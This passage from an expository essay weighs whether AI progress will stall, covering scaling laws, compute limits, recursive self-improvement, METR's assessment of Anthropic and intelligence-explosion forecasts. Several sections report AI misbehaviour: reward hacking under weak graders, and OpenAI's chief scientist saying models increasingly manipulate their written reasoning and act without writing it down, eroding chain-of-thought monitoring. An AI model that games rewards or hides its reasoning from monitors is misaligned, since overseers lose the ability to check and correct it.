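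Even this is too generous for the weather, because small disturbances grow faster than large ones. A storm system hundreds of kilometres wide changes over days, a thundercloud in under an hour, and a gust in seconds. In the standard theory of turbulence, an eddy half the size lasts about 0.63 times as long. Each time meteorologists halve the size of the smallest eddy they can measure, they therefore gain only 0.63 times as much extra forecasting time as they did from the previous halving. The total gain, 1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 and so on, never exceeds 2.7 times the first gain. Even with instruments that could measure eddies down to the scale of molecules, there would be a limit to how far ahead meteorologists could forecast. Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist who founded the modern study of chaos, estimated in 1969 that this limit is a little over two weeks.

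Heninger and Johnson put the practical limit for detailed weather forecasts at about ten days, after which they were worse than quoting the average weather for the date. AI has since improved forecasts considerably, though mostly inside that window. Google DeepMind's GenCast, which Ilan Price and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, produces a range of possible 15-day forecasts in eight minutes. It beat the leading conventional system, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 97% of the measures the researchers tried. For the tracks of tropical cyclones a few days ahead, it gave about 12 hours of extra warning, which is valuable to anyone in the cyclone's path but extends the forecasting horizon only slightly.

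One experiment suggests that the forecasting horizon itself may be further off. In *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*, from 2025, Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim took GraphCast, an earlier DeepMind model, and searched for the starting conditions that would have given the best forecasts for 2020. With those conditions, its forecasts stayed useful for more than 30 days. But they found the conditions by working backwards from the weather that later occurred, which no forecaster can do. When they fed the same conditions into a different AI model, most of the benefit vanished, so part of the adjustment had probably cancelled out GraphCast's own faults. Tobias Selz and George Craig had also found, in 2023, that an AI weather model failed to reproduce the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of very small errors. A model with that flaw can't be used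 to determine how far ahead the real atmosphere is predictable.

Heninger and Johnson extend the argument to people. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically. If whole brains do too, even a superintelligence couldn't predict exactly how a person would respond to what it said. They suggest that this would make people harder to manipulate, though they call the evidence about whole brains unsettled.

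I̶t̶ is doubtful how much protection this offers.

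## Data, computing power and diminishing returns in training

A task may leave plenty of room for better performance, but developers still have to train a system that can achieve it. Each further improvement takes more data and computing power than the last. People who expect AI progress to level off often cite scaling laws, the formulas that describe this pattern.

### How a scaling law works

In pre-training, a language model predicts text one token at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the correct one. The loss is 0 if that probability was 100%, 0.69 if it was 50%, and 4.6 if it was 1%. The average over a large body of text is the model's loss, L.

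Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion weights, to fit a formula for the loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The A term is the extra error from the model's limited size, and the B term is the extra error from limited data. Both terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow. E stays the same because text is partly unpredictable; for example, nobody can always tell whether a writer will choose "big" or "large".

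The published fit has E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The researchers also trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size the formula gives

1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

With ten times as many weights and ten times as many tokens, it gives

1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so the larger model needs about a hundred times as much computation. The geometric average of the probabilities it gives to the correct tokens is about 16%, compared with 14% for the smaller model. A perfect model would reach only 18%. Halving just the part of the loss due to limited data takes about 12 times as much data.

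Developers can also train better models without using more computation. Chinchilla used the same amount of computation as Gopher, an earlier model with four times as many weights, and beat it on a wide range of tests because it was trained on four times as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts Gopher and GPT-3 at one or two training tokens per weight, compared with Chinchilla's 20.

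The numbers in the fit were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the training runs from the colours of the dots in a published chart. They found that the original curve-fitting program had stopped too early. Their fit puts E at 1.82 and changes the two losses above to about 1.97 and 1.89. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) found systematic errors in another of the original team's methods. The floor is extrapolated rather than directly measured, and it applies to one collection of text.

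### Prediction error and capability

The floor on loss only limits how well a model can predict words, so a model near the floor may still become more capable. The loss is an average over all tokens, and most of them have little to do with whether the model can solve a hard problem. Suppose one token in a thousand is the decisive step in an argument, and the model's probability of getting it right rises from 1% to 90%. The average loss falls by only 0.0045, even though the model now usually gets right a step it almost always got wrong before.

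Researchers disagree about how suddenly such abilities appear. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes one team's finding that models acquire some abilities only once their loss falls below a threshold. Critics reply that the jumps come partly from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for an answer with nine digits right out of ten. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), better scoring removes only some of the irregularity, and one study found that as few as 39% of tasks improved predictably with scale.

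Chance also affects which skills a model learns. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes models of the same size that either solve a task reliably or fail it completely, depending on the random numbers they started with. Larger models are more likely to succeed. Averages over many tasks are steadier. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), average test results followed a single curve against loss across several model sizes and ways of stretching scarce data. Loss is therefore a fair guide to a model's general ability, but it is a poor way to predict whether the next model will have a particular dangerous skill.

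Small gains also add up over long tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a model that gets each step right with probability p and can't correct its mistakes. The longest task it completes half the time has about

H = ln(0.5)/ln(p)

steps. At 99% accuracy, H is 69. At 99.9% it is 693, so an improvement of less than one percentage point makes the feasible task ten times as long.

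Real models do not have a constant error rate. To test how they behave, the researchers gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best of this group, which had 32 billion weights, was wrong more than half the time within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns. Models also made more mistakes when the conversation contained their earlier mistakes, a problem that was fixed by letting them reason before answering but not by making them larger. When the researchers gave models many words at once, GPT-5, then a leading model, could carry out more than 2,100 steps.

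### Text, power, chips and money

The better argument for a ceiling is that the inputs will run out. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost has grown 3.5-fold a year. If a frontier training run costs $1 billion today, at that rate one would cost $150 billion in four years. The trend can't continue for long unless the economy changes a great deal.

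Text may run short first. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that people have published about 300 trillion tokens of usable text, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to have used all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032. Developers could still make models larger after that, and the researchers thought the benefit could be equivalent to up to another hundredfold increase in computation before the gains level off. Under the 2022 formula, even an infinitely large model trained on 300 trillion tokens would have a loss of about 1.73. That is close to the formula's floor, so by this measure the shortage of text raises the loss only slightly, though a small difference in loss may still matter.

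Electrical power looked like a harder limit in 2025. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reported Epoch AI's projection that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need nine gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors. No industrial site had ever used that much. But Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a summary of a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, judged that power was unlikely to hold back training before 2028 and that later shortages could probably be solved. Companies can build their own gas plants, add solar panels and batteries, or spread one training run over several sites.

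The limit on chips depends on how much of the world's supply the leading companies already use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their computing power every year while the world total triples, their share will double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% in five. After that they can grow only as fast as the total. To keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its annual spending each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to over $8 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of what the US economy now produces in a year.

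The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* reaches a similar conclusion. It predicts that growth in training computation will become three to four times slower at some point between 2027 and 2029. The next stretch of scaling would then take 20 to 25 years, compared with about six years for the previous stretch of the same size.

For now, financing limits the growth of computing power less than the sums involved suggest. Anthropic announced plans for data centres and chips when its revenue was below $9 billion a year, and lenders provided nearly $50 billion for them, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Google and the chip company Broadcom agreed to cover part of the losses if the payments stopped. For the chips, investors charged 8.5% interest on debt without that protection and 5.75% on most of the rest. The arrangement depends on AI revenue continuing to grow.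 If that revenue fell, the suppliers would lose money along with their customers.

Most of these estimates suggest that computing power will grow more slowly around the end of the decade, but none shows that progress would stop. Epoch AI notes that even if spending stayed constant, the number of chips would grow for years, the chips would keep improving, and researchers could train new models with the computing power they had.

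### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula covers only pre-training. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before answering and learn to do so largely through reinforcement learning. Epoch AI reports that the highest score on its capability index has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason this way. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) equates 8 points with the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

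Reinforcement learning reduces the need for human text because the model produces its own attempts. A developer can have a model try a mathematical problem a thousand times, then train on the attempts that reach the right answer. Training text written by a model is called synthetic data. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues thought synthetic data reliably improved models only in narrow fields such as mathematics and programming. A year later, Epoch AI considered its value better established because of reasoning models.

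Unfiltered synthetic data harms the models trained on it. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that when each generation of a model learned only from the previous generation's output, rare features of the original data disappeared and the text eventually became nonsense. A reliable check on the answers helps prevent this by adding information the model did not already have about whether each answer is right.

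Reinforcement learning also has diminishing returns. In pre-training, the model gets a correction at every token. When a developer rewards only the final result, an agent may work for a day and be marked only right or wrong, which is at most one bit of information. Longer tasks therefore need far more computation for each bit of feedback.

Researchers also dispute whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared models before and after such training. The trained models solved more problems with one try at each, but the original models solved at least as many when given hundreds of tries. This suggested that the models already had the skills and that training only made them use those skills more often. A team at Nvidia replied the same year by training a model for longer on more varied tasks, and found that it solved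 some problems the original model never did, however many tries the original had.

A test that allows hundreds of tries can credit the original model with tasks it rarely completes. If it succeeds 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 256 tries is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. For long tasks, the distinction between gaining a new ability and becoming more reliable at an old one matters much less. If the original model gets each step of a 100-step proof right half the time, it completes the whole proof about once in 10³⁰ attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 99%, the model completes the proof 37% of the time. Training has then made the proof achievable in practice, even though the original model could already do each step some of the time.

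### Learning from people and surpassing them

A model trained on human work can exceed human level, even if it only learns to predict text. But progress may well slow once the model has nobody better to copy, because copying is easier than discovery.

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the example of a web page that lists large numbers, each followed by the two primes that multiply to make it. The writer only had to multiply the primes, but a model that predicts them from the product has to factorise it, which is much harder. No model does this for very large numbers, but the example shows that predicting text can require more ability than its writer had.

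A model can also average out people's mistakes. In 2024, Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a model on chess games by players rated 1000 or lower, and it played at around 1500. Different weak players make different errors, so the move most of them would choose is often better than the move any one of them makes. But a model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, apparently because their games were less varied.

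Going much further takes search and a way to check the results. The model proposes many solutions, and a checker picks out the correct ones. Training on those makes similar solutions more likely, so the next round of search starts from better guesses and can succeed on harder problems. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program in the previous section, learned this way by playing against itself, with no human games. Human data can give a model a good starting point, but it doesn't determine how good the model can become. The method needs some correct solutions to learn from, so it fails on problems where every attempt is wrong.

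Mathematics suits this method because Lean can check the proofs. In May 2026 an OpenAI model settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur between points on a plane. Williams calls it the first somewhat famous problem that a language model resolved. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize. In October it released 706 significant results at once, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

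Alpöge contributed a good deal to that last proof. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had written a 900-page draft proof without AI, and Williams reports that experts are still checking it. A person may be able to prove the hypothesis unaided. Still, the Riemann hypothesis had been open for 167 years, and Claude had no published proof to copy, either for that problem or when it refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

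These results are strong evidence against a ceiling at human level in mathematics, but much weaker evidence about work that no program can check. Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that Lean checks only the reasoning, so experts still have to confirm that the statement in the code is the one they meant to prove.

A computer can check whether a proof is valid but cannot reliably judge whether an explanation is clear, and the Riemann project shows the difference. Besides the machine-checked proof, Alpöge tried to produce a version that people could read. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that this version grew to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

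Much valuable work is more like the explanation. A company can't try a merger ten thousand times and train on the ones that succeed. Developers can ask people or other models to grade such work, but that leaves more room for reward hacking. Some fields lie in between, because a laboratory experiment or a sales figure is a real check but takes weeks or months, where Lean may take seconds. Better graders may narrow the gap, and skill in mathematics may carry over to other work, though not yet far enough for any model to have passed Hong's test on Epoch AI's own work.

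### Past predictions of a stall

Recent predictions that AI progress was about to stall have a poor record. In March 2022, Gary Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. GPT-4 appeared a year later and did far better than earlier models on professional exams, although it still made up facts, a weakness Marcus had stressed.

Also in 2022, Villalobos and several of the same colleagues predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. They later moved the date to 2028, explaining that carefully filtered web pages had turned out to be at least as useful as books and scientific papers, and that models could learn from the same text several times.

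The next wave of predictions came in late 2024, when headlines declared scaling dead. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts how OpenAI's GPT-4.5 seemed to confirm them when it came out the following February and disappointed many people. The headlines were partly right about pre-training, but developers were already getting large gains from reinforcement learning, and progress on Epoch AI's index sped up.

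In May 2025 Josh You of Epoch AI warned that gains from this new source might soon slow as well. The Lowdown Blog's *AI Reasoning Model Gains May Slow By 2026 Due To Costs, Computing* (2025) quotes his forecast that reasoning training, then growing tenfold every three to five months, would "probably converge with the overall frontier by 2026". Whether or not that growth slowed, the index was still rising at 14 points a year in November 2026.

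Forecasters underestimated progress in mathematics too. Williams reports that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Forecasters with strong records gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the million-dollar problems by the end of 2026.

AI progress has stalled before, though. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British government that AI methods that worked on toy problems failed on larger ones, and both funding and progress declined for years. Optimists have also made bad predictions. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still employ radiologists.

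The recent predictions failed mostly because each concerned a single ingredient or method for which developers found a substitute. Computing power is harder to replace, because reinforcement learning, synthetic data and search all use large amounts of it. The prediction that its growth will slow around 2030 is therefore better founded than the earlier ones. Capability could still rise at its present rate if researchers, or AI systems doing research, find ways to get more from each chip.

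## How far AI that does AI research could raise capability

Even if computing power grows more slowly after 2030, AI systems might keep capability rising by finding ways to get more from each chip. The statistician I. J. Good made the general argument in 1965 that, because designing machines takes intelligence, a machine more intelligent than any person could design a better machine than any person could, and that the new machine could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and researchers now usually call it recursive self-improvement.

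Good's argument is a reason to think that improvement could continue, but it doesn't show whether improvement would speed up or how far it would go. Each improvement provides better researchers for the next round but also uses up one of the easier ideas, and the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

### When improvement speeds up

A chip factory takes years to build, but a developer can change its software in a day, so the simplest way to study the feedback loop is to hold the hardware fixed, assume AI does all the research, and work out what better software alone would do. Software here means training methods, training data and the code that runs the finished model. Software efficiency doubles when the same chips can do twice as much AI work of the same quality, for example by running 20,000 AI researchers instead of 10,000.

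How the loop unfolds depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort, meaning all the research done so far, doubles. If r is 2, doubling that total makes efficiency double twice, or quadruple. If r is 0.5, it raises efficiency by only 41%.

To double efficiency once, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The next doubling requires the same factor again from a larger base, so it takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last one did. But there are now twice as many AI researchers to do it. Dividing the extra work by the extra workers gives

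time for next doubling ÷ time for last doubling = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

At r = 1.5, each doubling of efficiency needs 1.59 times as much research as the last but takes about 79% as long. At r = 0.7, each doubling needs 2.69 times as much research and takes about 35% longer. At r = 1, each doubling needs twice as much research and takes the same time as the last.

Suppose the first doubling takes a month. With r = 1.5, ten doublings (a thousandfold gain) take 4.4 months. With r = 0.7, they take about four and a half years, but more than five of them happen in the first year. So if r is below 1, progress doesn't keep getting faster, but capability could still rise a long way before progress slows.

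If r stayed at 1.5 forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than five months. That is impossible, so r must fall at some point. A given set of chips can run only a finite number of different programs, and signals take time to cross the chips, so there is a best possible program. Close to that best program, doubling all the research ever done would bring hardly any improvement, so r would be close to zero.

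### Estimates of r and of the room for improvement

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard had halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If, for illustration, cumulative research effort doubled every year over the same period, r would be 12/8, or 1.5. The ends of the range would give 2.4 and 0.86, so even if research effort were known exactly, the data would not show whether r is above or below 1.

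Research effort is also hard to measure. Counting researchers gives a student the same weight as a leading scientist. Computing power for experiments grew along with the number of researchers, so attributing all the progress to researchers makes r too high. But efficiency figures mostly leave out new abilities, such as reasoning at length before answering, which makes r too low. Estimates of r for other kinds of software range from about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish to about 1.4 for image recognition.

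Forethought, a research non-profit in Oxford, has done the most thorough work on the question. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that r could well be above 1 when AI first takes over the research. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated the size of the effect. They assumed that r would start between 0.4 and 3.6 and fall as software improved, and that handing all the research to AI would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times faster.

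They estimated that efficiency could still improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten. GPT-4 took roughly 70 times as much computation to train as GPT-3, so the lower figure equals more than three such jumps and the upper figure nearly nine, without any new chips.

One reason to expect so much room for improvement is that people learn with relatively little computation. At Carlsmith's middle figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second, a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in 30 years. The largest AI training runs had passed 10²⁶ by 2025, and nothing suggests that the brain learns as efficiently as possible. However, this comparison makes the brain look more efficient than it is, because evolution had already shaped it before birth.

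Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that fully automating AI research would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These are years of progress at the recent pace, which includes gains from new chips. Davidson and Houlden call their inputs guesswork, so the percentages are better read as informed opinion. Still, their estimates favour a jump of several years over either no effect or an immediate leap to the physical limits.

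### Experiments, ideas and judgement

The strongest reason to expect a smaller increase is that AI research depends on experiments, which need chips. A new training method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so developers have to test it at scale. If a developer had a million AI researchers but no additional chips, their experiments might just wait longer to run.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on leading AI companies to estimate how easily research labour can replace computing power. They found that labour could replace it easily when they measured it as a company's total computing power, but hardly at all when they measured it as the number of experiments the company could run at the scale of its largest models.

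More efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, which partly answers the objection. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many tests on models of a given ability. AI researchers could also find mistakes before a test starts, stop hopeless tests early, and learn more from small models. These gains help less if the important discoveries appear only in the largest models, which keep growing.

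Ideas also get harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This is a good objection to assuming constant returns to research, but r already accounts for it. Even at r = 1.5, each doubling needs 59% more research than the last. The objection would defeat the argument for an explosion only if ideas got harder to find fast enough to push r below 1 early on.

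Deciding which research to do may take longer to automate than programming. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research, which includes deciding what to try. If AI speeds up only the engineering, research takes up a growing share of the total time and limits the overall speedup, an effect known as Amdahl's law.

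Some statistics already overstate how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic reported that its staff were producing eight times as much code as before. In a July 2026 note for METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, Thomas Kwa estimated that this meant only about 2.8 times as much research output if coding used to take half of their time. He took the square root of eight, which treats code and other work as equally important. Since research needs chips as well as people, he guessed that overall progress would double only when researchers became about 3.5 times as productive. Others at METR disagree with him.

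AI may still acquire research judgement through training. Many AI experiments have a measurable result, such as a lower loss, so developers can reward a model for correctly predicting which experiments will work. That feedback is slow and expensive, but far better than the feedback people get when learning to judge company mergers. AI systems that are cheap to run can also make up for mediocre judgement by trying more ideas, as long as each test needs few chips.

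Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* (June 2026) examines AI progress beyond the level of human researchers, but reaching that level would not guarantee that further progress is rapid. A model that proposes research no person understands is harder to grade, which leaves more room for reward hacking. Proofs and benchmark scores avoid some of this problem, but a benchmark is useful only while it measures something the developers want.

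### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Until late 2026, most evidence that AI was speeding up AI research came from AI companies' own statistics and staff surveys. Surveys are a poor guide. In 2025, METR timed 16 experienced programmers on real tasks with and without AI tools. They took 19% longer with the tools but believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved much since, but people may be no better at judging their own speed. In May 2026, METR criticised Anthropic for relying on a survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

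The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff work on it for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

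METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, that index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

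The result depends on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Anthropic's models may have been better in the past than their scores suggested, which would exaggerate the recent speed-up, or other companies may have tuned their models more closely to the tests.

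METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but called this highly uncertain. It was confident that the cause was not faster growth in training computation, a possibility Todd had raised in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The switch to reasoning models is harder to rule out as a cause. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, apparently because of those models. More than half of METR's comparison period came before Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, so part of the doubling could come from a better training method that people invented. METR thinks causes other than AI probably mattered in late 2025.

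Outsiders can't settle the point because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the important evidence it had to leave out. It also disclosed that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

METR found no bottleneck that would obviously stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. This is the finding most relevant to r, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it, so readers have to take it on trust.

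Anthropic's public account may have understated how much AI was speeding up its research. In August it told the public that the speedup was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

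We can't tell from a doubled pace of research whether r is above 1. AI assistance could double the pace once and then add little, or it could start a loop in which each gain arrives sooner than the last. To distinguish these cases, METR would need to measure how much each further improvement in the models speeds up research, after accounting for the effect of new chips.

### OpenAI's figures and "An Alien Mind"

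In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours, so this is roughly one agent running around the clock for each person at work. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) explains that the figure measures only how long the agents run. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes it as more than three days of research output for each day of human work, but an agent that spends eight hours on a useless experiment also adds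 a full workday.

Kahn reports that in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours, a person had to step in at least once. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the work that researchers gave to agents. Use varied widely, with the median researcher spending more than $600 a day on computing for agents and those at the 90th percentile spending more than $7,000.

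*OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that by November, agents were finishing 46% of the delegated tasks that take people two to four hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models. Researchers presumably delegate the tasks they expect to go well, so the success rate on all research tasks of that length is probably lower. Agents are useful and can do some tasks lasting days, but they fail too many shorter ones to be close to replacing the people who use them.

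OpenAI warned that research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress would probably rise more slowly than the company's measures of agent use. People still chose the research priorities and judged the results.

Its chief scientist went further the same day. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that internal results made him strongly expect that progress could continue at its present speed until AI systems were improving themselves. He expects capability to jump in the next few years by at least as much as it has recently. His opinion deserves more weight than most because he has seen unpublished results, but he also leads research at a company that is trying to build such a system.

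His account of past progress fits the objection about chips better than the idea of a software-only explosion. He thinks growth in computing power was the main driver, and that new algorithms were mostly discovered along the way by people who had access to that power. If that is right, r on fixed hardware is lower than the historical record suggests, because some of the gains credited to researchers came from their growing supply of chips.

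Pachocki also expects a bottleneck that the r model leaves out, which is people's confidence that they can tell what AI models are doing. OpenAI's main method is to read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. He reports that this is becoming less reliable because models mix their reasoning with messages that developers have to supervise, have become better at manipulating their written reasoning, and can do more without writing anything down. Low confidence would limit progress only if developers held back when they could not monitor a model. Pachocki wants them to, and hopes that voluntary slowdowns become common.

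### Forecasts of an intelligence explosion

Later that month, Pachocki co-wrote a paper from the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy whose more than 20 authors included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. It warned that automating AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports some of the paper's evidence. At Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI did with only light supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Tentative extrapolations suggested that AI could carry out research projects lasting months by mid-2028.

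The paper also calculates that, once AI reaches expert level, a single developer could run the equivalent of millions of top human researchers. The count is plausible, but these automated researchers would run on the same chips that their experiments need. A developer would have to divide its chips between running researchers and running experiments, and the best division might involve far fewer researchers.

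The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, expects the change sooner. Its main milestone is a "superhuman AI researcher", reached when an AI company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that this would probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down substantially. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, by contrast, do not assume that automated AI research leads to superintelligence.

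METR's report was the biggest reason for the change. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and 80% of the increase is due to AI, then AI alone has multiplied the pace by about 1.7. In the forecasting group's model, the chance of such a large effect by November was below 4%, even with the settings of its most aggressive forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo. On this measure, events were five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

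Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive. They got July or September 2027 by extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement along a straight line, late 2027 by extending Anthropic's data on how much of its work AI does, and mid-2028 by extending what staff said about their own productivity. They also reran their model, keeping only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7 figure, and got a median of February 2027.

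The agreement between these methods is weaker support than it appears, because several of them depend on figures from Anthropic. If Anthropic's tests exaggerate the recent acceleration, those methods will all be wrong. The February date is also doubtful because the model assigned the matching futures a very low probability before METR's report, and those futures may describe the present correctly for the wrong reasons. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted dates moved later. Lifland and colleagues describe their attempt to explain the model's failure as highly preliminary.

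Their record is mixed but better than that of most people who expected AI progress to stall. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had reached about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%. AI progress then began to outpace their revised forecasts. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's middle estimate for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only a slight change, less than three months before the sharp one.

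A superhuman researcher in 2027 is a real possibility, but the date is less certain than the narrow range of forecasts suggests. How far capability would rise afterwards is also uncertain. If r were then 0.7, the first year could still bring several years' worth of software progress, but later gains would come more slowly unless the chip supply kept growing.

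## How small harms are used as evidence of large ones

If AI capability may soon rise far above its present level, people need to know what they can infer about later harms from those recorded so far. Those who treat small harms as warnings rarely spell out their reasoning. Some update their beliefs after an incident. Others extrapolate from the number of accidents or the size of past losses, or argue that small and large harms would come from the same fault. These arguments need different assumptions, so an incident that supports one may not support the others.

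### How far one incident should move a belief

Suppose someone gives even odds to two views: that harm from AI grows with capability, and that it stays small. An AI agent then breaks into a company's network. The person judges that such an incident had a 90% chance of happening by now if harms grow. If harms stay small, the chance was still 60%, because criminals and careless operators exist either way. Bayes' rule multiplies the original odds by the ratio of these two figures:

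1 × 0.9/0.6 = 1.5

Odds of 1.5 to 1 are a probability of 60%, so the break-in has raised the person's belief in growing harm by only ten percentage points. If the incident had had only a 10% chance of happening on the view that harms stay small, the odds would have become 9 to 1, or 90%. However frightening an incident is, it is strong evidence for one view only if the rival view made it unlikely.

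With the original figures, a period without incidents would have been more informative. Its probability was 10% if harms grow and 40% if they stay small, so the odds that harms grow would have dropped to 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. Anyone who counts incidents as evidence of growing harm has to count their absence as evidence against it.

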